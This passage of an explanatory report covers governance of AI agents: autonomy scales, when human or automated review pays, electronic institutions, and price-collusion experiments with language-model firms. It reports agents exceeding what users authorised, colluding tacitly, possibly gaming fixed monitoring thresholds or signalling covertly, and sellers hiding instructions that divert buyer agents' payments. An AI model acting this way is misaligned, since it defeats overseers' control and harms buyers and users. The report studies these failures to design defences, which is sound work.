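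The usual solution is to narrow the agent's work until somebody can list its tasks. IMDA describes how Dayos, an enterprise software company, did this for its internal IT support. Dayos scored each type of ticket by how severe a mistake would be, whether the action was reversible, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles 60% of tickets, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30% it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve, and it does not touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes. This method suits IT tickets because they fall into a manageable number of types, but it would not suit a general assistant with a browser and an email account.

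For such general agents, Reid and colleagues suggest that a company could approve each of the agent's plans instead of the agent itself, which replaces one impossible assessment with many smaller ones. They also suggest that it could treat the agent like an apprentice and extend its duties as evidence of good work accumulates. But that evidence loses much of its value when the vendor changes the model, and a company can't hold an agent accountable as it can an employee.

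An assessor can also consider how much damage the agent's limits permit, without using the list of actions. The purchasing agent's contract caps its total spending at $120,000, so the assessor can judge whether the company could bear that loss without predicting individual orders. The cap doesn't cover leaked quotes or a damaged relationship with a supplier, so the company would need other limits for those.

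### Guidance from Singapore and the Five Eyes

IMDA published the current version of its framework in May 2026, the same month as the Five Eyes guidance. Both documents recommend a unique identity for every agent, a central record, minimal permissions and human approval for actions that are hard to reverse. They differ most in how much they would let an agent do.

The Five Eyes agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Until security practices and standards mature, they want organisations to plan for unexpected behaviour and to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency. IMDA asks organisations to weigh each use case's risks against its benefits, limit the agent accordingly, and decide whether they can tolerate the remaining risk.

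The agencies use a procurement agent to illustrate their concern. An organisation gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, but reviews its permissions only at deployment. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through the agent. The logs look normal because a trusted agent performed every action.

The buying company's purchasing agent has much narrower access, but it can spend up to $50,000 without a person's approval, which is hard to call low-risk. A company that followed the agencies' advice would probably have the agent prepare orders and a person place them. IMDA also lists payments among the actions that may need human approval, but one set-up it describes requires approval only above a predefined amount, which would allow the company's current arrangement.

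IMDA's document is useful for deciding what leaders, product teams, security teams and users should each be responsible for. The agencies' document treats agents as part of ordinary cyber security and gives far more technical detail, including a central service that checks identity and authorisation for each request.

The agencies suggest that several agents jointly approve actions with moderate stakes, with a person added only when the stakes are high. This recommendation looks weak given the experiments on correlated errors, since agents built on similar models may all approve the same bad order.

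## Agent autonomy against organisational control: what to allow and what to review

The Five Eyes agencies would give the purchasing agent less freedom than IMDA would, and either choice involves a trade-off. An agent that acts alone is faster and may find a solution nobody specified. If Northfield is out of stock, the sourcing agent might find refurbished servers that cost half as much and arrive in two days. Control makes the agent more predictable and lets someone step in, such as a buyer who knows that the company's insurer won't cover refurbished hardware.

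### Scales of autonomy

Companies can describe an agent's freedom on a scale. According to *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), such scales go back to one with ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. Beheshti and colleagues use five levels and give the minimum control for each. The last column applies them to the buying company:

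| Level | What the agent does | Control required | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Advises | Provenance and explanation | Explains which server fits, and cites its sources |
| L1 | Recommends using a tool | Human approval | Fills in an order for a person to approve |
| L2 | Acts within bounds | Delegation contract and harness | Orders approved hardware up to $50,000 |
| L3 | Coordinates many steps | Continuous monitoring and revocation | Runs a purchase from request to order |
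| L4 | Acts alone where the stakes are high | Certification, audit and a liability model | Signs a three-year supply contract |

The scale mixes the agent's independence with the stakes of its work. Independence increases up to L3, but L4 differs from L3 mainly in the stakes. An agent that helps with one very risky decision under close supervision so has no obvious place on the scale.

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework from ExxonMobil, uses one scale for what an agent can do (C1 to C5) and another for what it may do (A1 to A5). The paper compares this to human organisations, where someone fully able to do a task may still need approval. At A1 the agent runs a small task when a person calls it, and at A2 it gives advice. At A3 it acts under supervision, and each action needs approval, a way to reverse it or some other safeguard. At A4 people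 set the goal and the constraints but don't approve individual steps, and some actions may be irreversible. At A5 people only set policy.

An organisation first assesses the agent's capability, which limits the level of permission it can have, so a C3 agent can go no higher than A3. The organisation then lowers the permitted level until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high even at A1, the organisation has to redesign the application. The purchasing agent might have the skills for A4, but the company can hold it at A3 by letting it place only orders that the company can cancel. Zheng and colleagues expect most applications to stay between A1 and A3.

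A single agent can also have different levels of autonomy for different actions. On *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a platform for scientific computing, agents edit files in the user's project without asking. They need approval to submit a workflow or to write elsewhere in the user's home directory, where a change could loosen their own permissions. The platform's operators have not yet moved any type of action to autopilot, the highest level.

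### When a review is worth its cost

A level still leaves the company to decide which actions a person should check. Let *q* be the chance that an action is harmful, *L* the loss if it goes ahead, *d* the share of harmful actions that reviewers catch, and *c* the cost of one review. The expected loss is *qL* without review and *q*(1 − *d*)*L* + *c* with it, so review pays when

$$q \times d \times L > c$$

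Suppose one order in 1,000 is harmful, reviewers catch 70% of harmful orders, and a review costs $5. Then review pays when the possible loss exceeds

$$\frac{5}{0.001 \times 0.7} \approx \$7{,}140$$

The possible loss can differ greatly from the price. If the company can return a $41,000 order for a 10% fee, it risks only $4,100, so the review isn't worth its cost. It may risk far more with a free trial that gives a supplier access to customer records. The chance of harm also varies. If one in 100 first orders from new suppliers is harmful, reviewing them is worth the cost when the possible loss is above $714.

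Reviewers also stop some sound orders. If they stop 1% of them and each delay costs $500, the average cost of a review rises by almost $5, which doubles the threshold to about $14,280.

The catch rate *d* is the hardest of these numbers to know. Reid and colleagues suggest measuring it by slipping known errors into the approval queue and counting how many the reviewers find. They also suggest comparing what reviewers find under a normal workload with what people find when they have enough time.

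Published catch rates vary widely. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which 1,053 paid testers used Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. At that catch rate, the threshold for reviewing an order would rise from $7,140 to about $36,800.

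In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) found a much higher rate among people from outside the software industry. Participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages. Those who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones.

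One likely reason for the difference is that over a third of the requests in Yan's study were out of bounds and the interface described each in plain language, while Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command among many routine ones. Harmful server orders would also be rare, so the lower figure is the more relevant warning. But the testers were not working on their own projects and had little reason to care about the outcome.

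### What overload does to reviewers

Suppose a large company's agents take 6,000 actions an hour and send 1% of them to people for review. At five minutes each, those 60 reviews take 300 minutes, which is enough work to occupy five reviewers full time. If the agents send 10%, the company needs fifty reviewers. Neither figure allows for breaks or for busy periods, when a backlog would build up.

If the company doesn't hire enough reviewers, each review gets less attention. Reid and colleagues describe how reviewers come to trust the system's output, tire of repeated requests and approve by reflex. Eventually they may lose the skills they need to judge the work. Anthropic's testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

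Reviewing more actions can therefore prevent less harm. Suppose agents send 1% of their actions to human reviewers, and this 1% contains 80% of all harmful actions. If unhurried reviewers catch 70% of those, they stop 56% of all harmful actions. If the agents send 10% of their actions instead, the reviews might cover 95% of harmful actions, but overloaded reviewers who catch only 30% of those would stop 28.5% of the total.

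Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum workload for each reviewer. When the queue exceeds it, the system should slow down, pause less important agents or call in more people. They also recommend leaving some decisions for people to make from scratch, so that people keep using their skills.

Asking users to approve larger decisions may also help. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests for individual permissions. Some of the rejected plans were probably harmless but not what the user wanted, so the difference shows that people engage with plans, not that they catch more dangers in them.

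People can also set rules in advance. Yan had a third group choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the share of overreach this group blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than in the group that reviewed every action. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. They then approved two-thirds of the out-of-bounds requests they saw. The study does not establish why they were more lenient. If the buying company sets a spending limit instead of an "ask" rule, it decides in advance how much the agent can spend.

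### What the economics of delegation suggests

Managers had to choose what to allow and what to review long before there were AI agents. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes the right to make a decision from effective control over it. A manager who has the right but lacks the time or information to use it tends to approve whatever a subordinate proposes, so the subordinate has the real authority. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of these approvals are probably harmless, but if agents propose a company's orders, a manager's signature on each one doesn't show that people are deciding what the company buys.

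In *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002), Wouter Dessein compares delegating a decision to a subordinate with asking the subordinate for advice. A subordinate with different aims slants the advice, so the manager discounts it and loses useful information. Delegation makes full use of what the subordinate knows, but the decision then reflects the subordinate's aims. Dessein finds that delegating is better as long as the difference in aims is small compared with the manager's uncertainty.

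A simplified version leaves out the advice. Suppose the cost of a decision grows with the square of its distance from the best one. A manager whose guesses have a standard deviation of σ loses σ² on average, while a fully informed agent with a constant bias *b* loses *b*². The manager should delegate if

$$b^2 < \sigma^2$$

Suppose Helen Marsh estimates how much memory a server needs, and her errors have a standard deviation of 128 gigabytes. Her AI agent knows the right amount but always buys 64 gigabytes too much. She should let the agent decide, because its error is smaller than her typical error. If it always bought 200 gigabytes too much, her own estimate would be better.

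The comparison with employees has limits:

- Marsh can guess what an employee wants from pay and career prospects. She has no such guide to an agent's bias, which can change with the wording of a prompt or with hidden text in a supplier's message.
- In Aghion and Tirole's model, subordinates with the right to decide put more effort into finding good options. There is no reason to expect this from a language model.
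- The agent doesn't simply know more than its principal. It may know every current quote, while only Marsh knows that the data centre is about to close.

Some differences between agents and employees favour delegating to agents. The company can test an agent on thousands of simulated purchases before trusting it, which it can't do with a new employee. It may also be able to correct an agent's constant bias. If Marsh subtracted 64 gigabytes from every recommendation, an employee who wanted bigger servers would start asking for more, but an agent that didn't know about the correction would have no reason to. Reid and colleagues leave open whether companies should keep managing agents like human workers, since existing management structures were built around human constraints.

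### How much freedom people grant in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. Among those with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5% for new users.

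Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but most interruptions weren't made to prevent harm. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). More interruptions therefore don't show that experienced users would catch a dangerous action.

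Agents also limit their own autonomy by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. A company can't rely on these questions alone, because an agent that doesn't recognise its mistake has no reason to ask.

On Anthropic's public API, 73% of tool calls appeared to have some human involvement, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. A model made these classifications and tended to overestimate human involvement. Almost half of the calls came from software engineering, where people can test the result before using it, whereas orders for servers are harder to reverse.

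People report more caution in surveys than Claude Code's usage records suggest. eWeek's *85% Reject an AI Boss* cites a Stack Overflow survey from May 2026 in which 63% of respondents said they rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot. In another survey, 65% of teams using agents let them write data only with a human in the loop, and 25% gave them full autonomy. But Anthropic reported in August that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions began in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. The surveys and the Claude Code data cover different people, so the gap doesn't prove that anyone misreported their habits.

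Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% approved by default, and 33.6% had become less careful over time. They were most willing to grant limited access, with 98.1% more likely to approve a read-only request and 81.3% a request with a clearly bounded scope. But 61.7% would never give an agent sensitive data, and 56.1% would never give it full administrator access.

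### Autonomy earned by track record

Beheshti and colleagues want agents to earn trust through their operational record, with the amount of trust depending on the stakes. The buying company could start by requiring approval for every order, then drop that requirement for small orders after a year without serious mistakes.

But a clean record has to be long to prove much. To be 95% confident that fewer than one order in 1,000 is harmful, the company needs about 3,000 orders without a harmful one, because

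$$0.999^{3000} \approx 0.05$$

A company that places 40 server orders a year would need 75 years. It can add simulated orders, but these test only the situations somebody thought to simulate. A record of small cable orders is also weak evidence of how the agent would handle a large order from a new supplier.

The company should also record errors in what the agent proposes, because completed orders will look better than the agent's own work if reviewers correct its mistakes before the orders go out. It should not treat approvals as proof of quality either. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, so a system that expands an agent's freedom after 50 approvals might be doing so because reviewers stopped paying attention.

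A model update also makes an agent's track record less informative, but users do not seem to rebuild trust from scratch with each release. In Anthropic's February study, the longest turns nearly doubled in length over three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45, and the increase was smooth across model releases.

A careful company would run the new version on past requests without letting it place orders, and compare its proposals with the earlier ones. It could also lower the agent's permitted level until it has new evidence, which Zheng and colleagues' framework allows. Beheshti and colleagues list retesting after updates as an open research question. The harness and its spending limits stay the same when the model changes, so the company can still rely on them.

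### Automated reviewers

A second model can review an agent's actions without the fatigue that affects human reviewers. In *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 papers and open-source systems and examined five commercial agents. The commercial agents tended to offer AI checks as the only alternative to constant permission requests, and users could not always control those checks.

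Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such check. Routine actions, such as reading files, go ahead without it. For riskier actions, a fast filter either allows them or flags them for a slower review with written reasoning. The reviewer receives the user's messages and the proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, which could persuade it to approve, or tool results, which might contain hidden instructions.

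The check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but inferred more permission from the user's words than the user had given. In purchasing, for example, it might treat "sort out the failed servers" as permission to buy new ones.

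In the August test, the automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. Anthropic ran this comparison itself to support a change to its product, using people who were approving prompts in a test environment. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes.

The test results suggest that adding a person to an automated check catches few extra commands. The check missed 116 commands, and the testers caught six of them, or 5%, well below their overall rate of 13.6%. Adding the testers would have raised the total caught from 89.0% to only 89.6%. People who saw fewer prompts might do better.

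An automated reviewer can make the same errors as the agent it reviews, just as models that vote on an answer can share errors. Reid and colleagues add that a model used as a judge may be too agreeable towards the system it evaluates, and that agents trained on its verdicts may learn to exploit its weaknesses. Hiding the agent's explanations from the reviewer keeps them from persuading it, but does not prevent both models from misunderstanding something in the same way.

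Automated review changes which orders a person should see. If it costs one cent per order and catches 83% of harmful orders, it is worth using on any order that could lose the company more than about $12. It also reduces the chance that a remaining order is harmful from 0.1% to 0.017%. A human review that costs $5 and catches 70% of the remaining harmful orders is then worth its cost only when the possible loss exceeds about $42,000, close to the company's current limit of $50,000. If reviewers catch only 5% of those orders, the threshold rises to almost $600,000, and the company should improve its human reviews before adding more.

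### Tight limits and what they cost

The case for a tight scope is that its protection doesn't depend on alert reviewers or a well-behaved model, because the harness enforces the $120,000 cap. An agent with a tight scope is also easier to approve.

The argument against these limits is that they can remove the reason for using an agent. If they leave the agent only procedural tasks, a fixed program is often the better choice. A sourcing agent that may only request quotes for listed models from listed suppliers would never find the refurbished servers.

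Tight controls can also lead people to evade them. The payroll company Gusto adopted Claude Code's automated review because its engineers were responding to constant prompts by bypassing permission checks entirely. In its February study, Anthropic argues against requiring a person to approve every action, because this adds friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells agents and benefits if customers give them more freedom, but its argument is consistent with Yan's finding that people approve many actions they never asked for.

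The two cases conflict less if the company separates finding an option from committing to it. Searching and proposing carry little risk, and that is where an agent is most likely to come up with something unexpected. The company could set its rules like this:

| Action | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Search for suppliers, ask for quotes, propose substitutes | The agent, within limits on what it may disclose |
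| Order listed hardware with a small possible loss | The agent, after fixed rules and an automated review |
| Order from a new supplier, or risk more than about $42,000 | A person who sees the original request and the agent's plan |
| Buy anything outside the delegation contract | Nobody, until the owner changes the contract |

Under these rules, the sourcing agent can find the refurbished servers and explain why they might suit, and a buyer who knows about the insurance can turn them down. This separation works less well when the benefit depends on committing quickly. If a supplier's discount lasts an hour and the reviewer takes two, the company loses the discount. It must either authorise such purchases in advance, up to a loss it can bear, or accept missing some of them.

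## Governing shared platforms: common rules and how they are enforced

When the company trades with Northfield on a marketplace under federated governance, it relies on Northfield's promises and on software that both sides' agents must go through.

Reid and colleagues distinguish an agreement layer from an infrastructure layer. The agreement is a contract between the principals that covers their duties, who pays when something goes wrong, and how they settle disputes. The infrastructure is the technology they share, such as message formats, identity checks, usage limits and monitoring. Members can write the agreement together, but on a marketplace the operator usually sets the terms. Such a market already exists on the buyer's side, where agents from the company Pactum negotiate for Walmart within set limits, though its suppliers still use people.

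A marketplace for server hardware might divide its rules like this:

| Rule | What the infrastructure does | What the agreement does |
|---|---|---|
| Only members may trade | Refuses agents without a member's credential | Says who can join and who can be expelled |
| Every quote states an arrival date | Rejects a quote without one | Defines "arrival" |
| Each buyer may send 60 quote requests an hour | Blocks the 61st | Sets the quota and the price of a larger one |
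| Sellers set their prices independently | Flags suspicious patterns | Bans collusion and sets the penalty |
| Servers arrive on the promised date | Nothing, because it cannot see the delivery | Sets the compensation and names an arbitrator |

The infrastructure can prevent a breach only if the breach has to pass through it. The agreement also covers what members do elsewhere, but people and courts have to enforce it, so it takes effect slowly, after the breach, and only if somebody notices.

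### Software that checks every move

Researchers built platforms of this kind two decades ago. Marc Esteva, Carles Sierra and their colleagues called them electronic institutions. *An Integrated Development Environment for Electronic Institutions* (Arcos, Esteva and colleagues, 2005) describes them as defining "the rules of the game in agent societies".

*AMELI* (Esteva, Rosell and colleagues, 2004) presented software to run such an institution. Agents on AMELI never contact each other directly. An agent sends each message to a program called a governor, which passes it to a scene manager. The scene manager stores the rules of the current activity and tracks what has happened in it. If the rules allow the message at that point, the scene manager sends it on through the recipients' governors. Otherwise it stops the message, and the governor notifies the sender that the action failed.

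One example is an auction in which buyers and sellers both name prices. When the buyer BIGWire bids for 0 units at €18, the scene manager rejects the bid. The rules can also create obligations, such as a buyer's duty to pay after accepting an offer. The buyer's governor keeps this duty on record until the payment message arrives.

AMELI accepts agents of any design, so the same approach should work for agents built on language models. But *Where Reliability Lives* (2026) found no earlier experiments that measured whether such guarantees hold regardless of what is inside the agents. Earlier researchers had inferred from the design of their systems that the guarantees would hold.

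Criado, Argente and colleagues, in *Norm enforceability in Electronic Institutions*, distinguish two ways to secure compliance. Regimentation makes a breach impossible, as when AMELI stops a bid. Enforcement detects a breach and responds to it. Neither works if the institution cannot observe the breach. The paper illustrates this problem with mWater, an electronic market for water rights. By law, people may draw water only if they hold a right to it, but the market cannot detect who is pumping. It may not even have a record of who holds the right, because registering a sale is up to the buyer and seller. Criado and colleagues therefore add a grievance procedure that anyone in the market can start.

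The server marketplace has the same limitation. Even if every message from Northfield's agent were flawless, Northfield could still ship used servers, and the platform would learn of it only if the buyer complained.

### Contracts between independent partners

Pilarcos, a design from the University of Helsinki, starts from the fact that companies on a shared platform remain independent. Kutvonen (2012) argues in *Multi-tier agent architecture for open service ecosystems* that nobody can force these companies to act or refrain from acting. They can only agree in advance on what counts as a violation and what the consequences are.

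In Pilarcos, a company that wants to work with others picks a published template, which lists the roles in the collaboration and how they interact. A shared service finds a provider for each role and checks that the providers' offers are compatible. The companies then negotiate, each using its own private criteria, and record the result in an electronic contract. The contract is a running program that tracks progress, accepts reports of breaches and lets the partners replace a member partway through. Each company monitors the collaboration from its own side and decides for itself whether to report a violation.

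A buyer that gets its money back may not bother to warn others. Kutvonen draws on social research to argue that penalties alone for misbehaviour support only a slightly larger community than no rules at all. The community can keep growing if failing to report misbehaviour also counts as misbehaviour. A marketplace could put a duty to report in its agreement, though it would be hard to prove that a member had noticed a breach and kept quiet.

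*Automating governance of open service ecosystems and conformant adaptive collaborations* (Kutvonen, 2015) applies the design to a fictitious health service. An elderly patient needs a hip operation, laboratory tests and a place in a nursing home, which different organisations provide under one electronic contract. The health authority can see when her care falls behind schedule, and can look across many such contracts to see whether patients in general wait too long. The example shows how a platform could monitor many contracts at once, but not how well this would work in a real health service.

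### Price collusion without a conversation

Some harms arise even when every member follows the procedures. Suppose Northfield and a rival each tell their sales agent to maximise profit, and each agent can see the other's prices. Over many adjustments, each learns that the other soon matches a price cut, so cutting gains nothing, but often follows a price rise. Prices settle above the competitive level without the agents ever exchanging a message.

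Reid and colleagues point out that this failure benefits the companies whose agents cause it. Northfield has little reason to look for collusion by its own agent, so the platform must require every seller to monitor its agents and must also watch prices across the market. Agents may also coordinate through signals hidden in ordinary messages or actions, so reading their conversations can miss some coordination.

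The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software that did not use language models became widely available in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) had no data on which stations had adopted the software, so it inferred adoption from sudden changes in how each station set prices. Stations that adopt may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits, so the study used adoption by a station's headquarters to predict adoption by the station itself.

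Margins rose after stations adopted the software, but only at stations with local competitors. Harrington (2024) cites this result as evidence of harm to competition. If the software had only predicted demand better, margins at monopoly stations should have risen too. Reid and colleagues estimate that margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three stations, so a margin of 8 cents a litre would become about 11 cents.

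Language models can also learn to divide a market. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, describe a simulation by Lin and colleagues (2024) in which two firms, run by OpenAI models from the GPT-4o generation or earlier, sold the same two goods. Each firm could make one good for $40 and the other for $50, and each was cheaper at a different good. In every round they chose how much to produce, and the price of each good followed from the total quantity *Q*:

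$$P = 100 - \frac{Q}{2}$$

This is a Cournot market, in which firms compete by choosing how much to produce. If each firm chooses its best response to the other, the cheaper producer of each good makes about 47 units and the other firm makes about 27. Each good then sells for $63.33, and each firm earns about $1,444 a round from the two goods combined. If each firm instead makes only the good it can produce more cheaply, at 60 units, the price rises to $70 and each firm earns $1,800 a round.

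The firms could not communicate and their instructions did not mention collusion, but when their costs differed in this way, each firm took over the good it could produce more cheaply in all ten reported runs. This division wasn't very profitable, though. The firms often settled near 80 units from one and 5 from the other, which by the formula gives a price of $57.50, below the competitive price. A divided market is therefore a warning sign, but it does not prove that buyers paid more.

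### Fines imposed by a public rulebook

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used this market to test whether a platform can stop such behaviour. They compared three conditions: no governance, a written ban on collusion in each agent's prompt, and a governance graph. The graph is a public, machine-readable rulebook that lists the statuses a firm can have and what moves it from one to another. A firm starts as active and can be warned, fined and finally suspended, but it can also regain active status.

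After each round, a program called the Oracle checks the published results for four signs:

- the firms change their output in step;
- their quantities stay unusually similar for several rounds;
- one firm dominates a good;
- a firm concentrates on one good.

The Oracle applies fixed thresholds and uses no language model. A second program, the Controller, then imposes the penalty and can make only the moves listed in the graph. The fine is 35% of the round's profit at the lowest level, rising to 75% and then 100%, with a minimum of $200. A firm earns a credit towards a smaller fine after two rounds of improvement.

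The penalties should deter a firm that cares only about profit if

$$pS \geq \Delta\pi$$

Here *p* is the chance that collusion leads to a penalty, *S* is the expected cost of the penalty and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. In the example above, Δπ is about $356. If the chance of a fine is one half, a 35% fine on $1,800 has an expected cost of $315, which is less than Δπ. A 75% fine has an expected cost of $675, which is more than Δπ.

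The researchers ran each condition 90 times, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in pairs of the same model and of different models. They scored each run from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe):

| Result | No governance | Ban in the prompt | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

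The graph lowered the average score, an improvement, for all six pairings. The written ban made little difference overall, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents scored worse with it (3.60) than without it (2.93).

The system took action in 81 of the 90 governed runs, so the threat of a penalty was rarely enough by itself. It issued 303 warnings and 427 fines but only 12 suspensions. Governed agents also received a notice each round with their standing and advice on how to recover, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the fines and how much from the notices.

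The scoring also has a weakness, because it measures the same two things the Oracle penalises: how far each firm specialises and how far one firm dominates each good. Agents that learned to avoid those signs would score well even if they had found another way to keep prices high. Lower profits don't rule this out, since the fines also reduced them. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might game fixed thresholds, and that a market with two firms and no contracts is much simpler than a real one. The experiment gives good reason not to rely on a ban in the prompt, but a marketplace would still need to check what its buyers pay.

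### When everyone takes a little too much

Members can also damage a platform by overusing something they share. Suppose the suppliers' agents can answer 6,000 quote requests an hour, and 100 buyers' agents send 50 each, so all 5,000 get an answer. If the buyers' agents then find that fresher quotes save money and each doubles its requests, 4,000 of the 10,000 requests go unanswered.

A considerate buyer can't fix this alone. If the company goes back to 50 requests while the others each send 100, it gets about 30 answers and they get about 60 each. Reid and colleagues conclude that voluntary restraint fails under such pressure and that the shared rules have to limit use. The platform could charge for requests, ration them or give each buyer a quota of 60.

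A resource that regrows can still collapse if its users take too much. If a lake holds 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever remains at the end of each month doubles, up to 100 tonnes, five agents can each take 10 tonnes a month forever. If they each take 12, the lake is empty in the third month. GovSim, a set of simulations by Piatti and colleagues, gave language models problems of this kind involving a fishery, a pasture and pollution. Reid and colleagues report that, with neutral instructions, the models usually exhausted the resource quickly even though a sustainable strategy was available.

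People have often done better. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems that communities had kept going for generations, and found that the lasting ones tended to share eight features:

- clear limits on who may use the resource;
- rules that suit local conditions;
- a say for users in changing the rules;
- monitors who are users themselves or answer to them;
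- penalties that start small and grow with repeated breaches;
- quick and cheap ways to settle disputes;
- outside authorities that respect the users' right to organise;
- for large resources, several layers of organisation, one inside another.

Some of these are easy to implement in software. A platform can count every request, and the governance graph already has escalating penalties. A commercial marketplace is weaker on the third and fourth, because its operator usually writes the rules and does the monitoring. The people in the communities Ostrom studied also lived with the consequences of their choices. An agent does not, so the platform has to penalize the agent's principal.

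### Synchronised orders and circuit breakers

Collusion benefits the sellers, but nobody gains when sourcing agents all order early, as in the memory-chip shortage described earlier. The danger is that early orders raise the price, which prompts still more orders.

Let *x* be the number of extra orders in one round, and suppose each of them triggers *g* more in the next:

$$x_{t+1} = g\,x_t$$

If the news causes 100 extra orders and *g* is 0.5, the next rounds bring 50, 25 and so on, and the total never exceeds 200. If *g* is 1.2, the surge grows, and ten rounds later a single round brings about 619 extra orders. A small change in how strongly agents react can turn a brief disturbance into a crisis. Reid and colleagues cite the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading contributed to a fall that temporarily erased about $1 trillion from US share values.

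One of the two remedies they suggest is a compulsory delay between an agent's decision and the transaction. If each round takes a minute, ten rounds pass before anyone has understood the problem. With an hour's delay, ten rounds take ten hours, which gives suppliers time to announce how much stock they really have. The delay reduces *g* only if people or agents use the time to learn something.

The other remedy is a circuit breaker with several stages. The marketplace might limit each buyer's order rate when total orders reach three times the normal level, and pause trading at five times. This stops the surge whatever its cause, but it also stops a hospital from replacing servers that have just failed. The marketplace could exempt small replacement orders, though agents might then split large orders into small ones.

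Reid and colleagues want to keep the trigger for limits on a shared resource secret so that agents cannot game it. A secret trigger is hard to reconcile with a public rulebook like the governance graph, which lets members check that the operator applied the rules correctly. As a compromise, the operator could publish the stages and their consequences, keep the exact thresholds private, and let an outside auditor confirm after each pause that the market had crossed a threshold.

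### Agents that take the first offer

The design of a marketplace also affects which sellers win. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market at Microsoft to study this. Customers' agents search for businesses, ask questions, receive offers and pay. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. Each customer wants certain items and features, and the researchers measure the benefit of a purchase as

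$$U = V \times F - P$$

*V* is the value of a suitable purchase to the customer, set at twice the average price of the items, and *P* is the price paid. *F* is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't. If the average price is $10, a customer who pays $9 for a meal gains $11 ($20 − $9) if it is suitable and loses $9 if it isn't.

When the platform gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. With an ordinary text search, they did worse but still beat a buyer who picked the cheapest restaurant with the right menu and ignored the other requirements.

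As the list of search results grew from three businesses to 100, the total benefit to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it may be capable of better results. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many were listed.

The agents also tended to accept whichever offer arrived first. Depending on the model and the market, they chose the first offer 60% to 100% of the time and hardly ever chose the third. On such a platform, Northfield would gain more from a faster sales agent than from a lower price. The marketplace could hold all quotes until a deadline and release them together, though Bansal and colleagues did not test this. Doing so would remove the reward for speed, but an agent might still favour whichever quote it read first.

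Some sellers in the simulation cheated by inventing awards, making false warnings about competitors or hiding instructions to the buyer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted these tactics almost completely. GPT-4o and two smaller open models were more vulnerable, and hidden instructions often diverted all their payments to the cheating seller. A platform that admits any model therefore can't rely on buyers to detect fraud. It could check sellers' claims before publishing them, and a reputation system might help afterwards.

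These results come from models that were current in 2025 and from invented businesses. The agents also didn't learn from one purchase to the next, so the study can't show whether buyers would learn to avoid a dishonest seller or sellers would find better tricks.

### Joining the records of several companies

Suppose the servers arrive on 3 February, and the company says Northfield promised them for 29 January. Each side has its own log and could have edited it. To settle such a dispute, Reid and colleagues recommend an identity system that links every agent to its principal, a shared log that reveals tampering, and a signature from each member on the records of its own agents.

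A log can reveal tampering by including a fingerprint of each record in the next. If *r* is a record and *H* is a function that turns any text into a short code, then

$$h_n = H(h_{n-1}, r_n)$$

Changing an old record changes its code and every later code, so members who have kept a copy of a recent code can detect the change. Members don't have to reveal the records. The company and Northfield could keep their messages private, put only the codes in the shared log, and show the messages to an arbitrator if they disagree.

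Northfield's signature proves that it stands by a record, but the record could still be false. For example, Northfield could sign a statement that the servers left on 26 January when they were still in the warehouse. The company could use the log to hold Northfield to its statement, but it would need evidence from outside the platform, such as the carrier's receipt, to prove the statement false.

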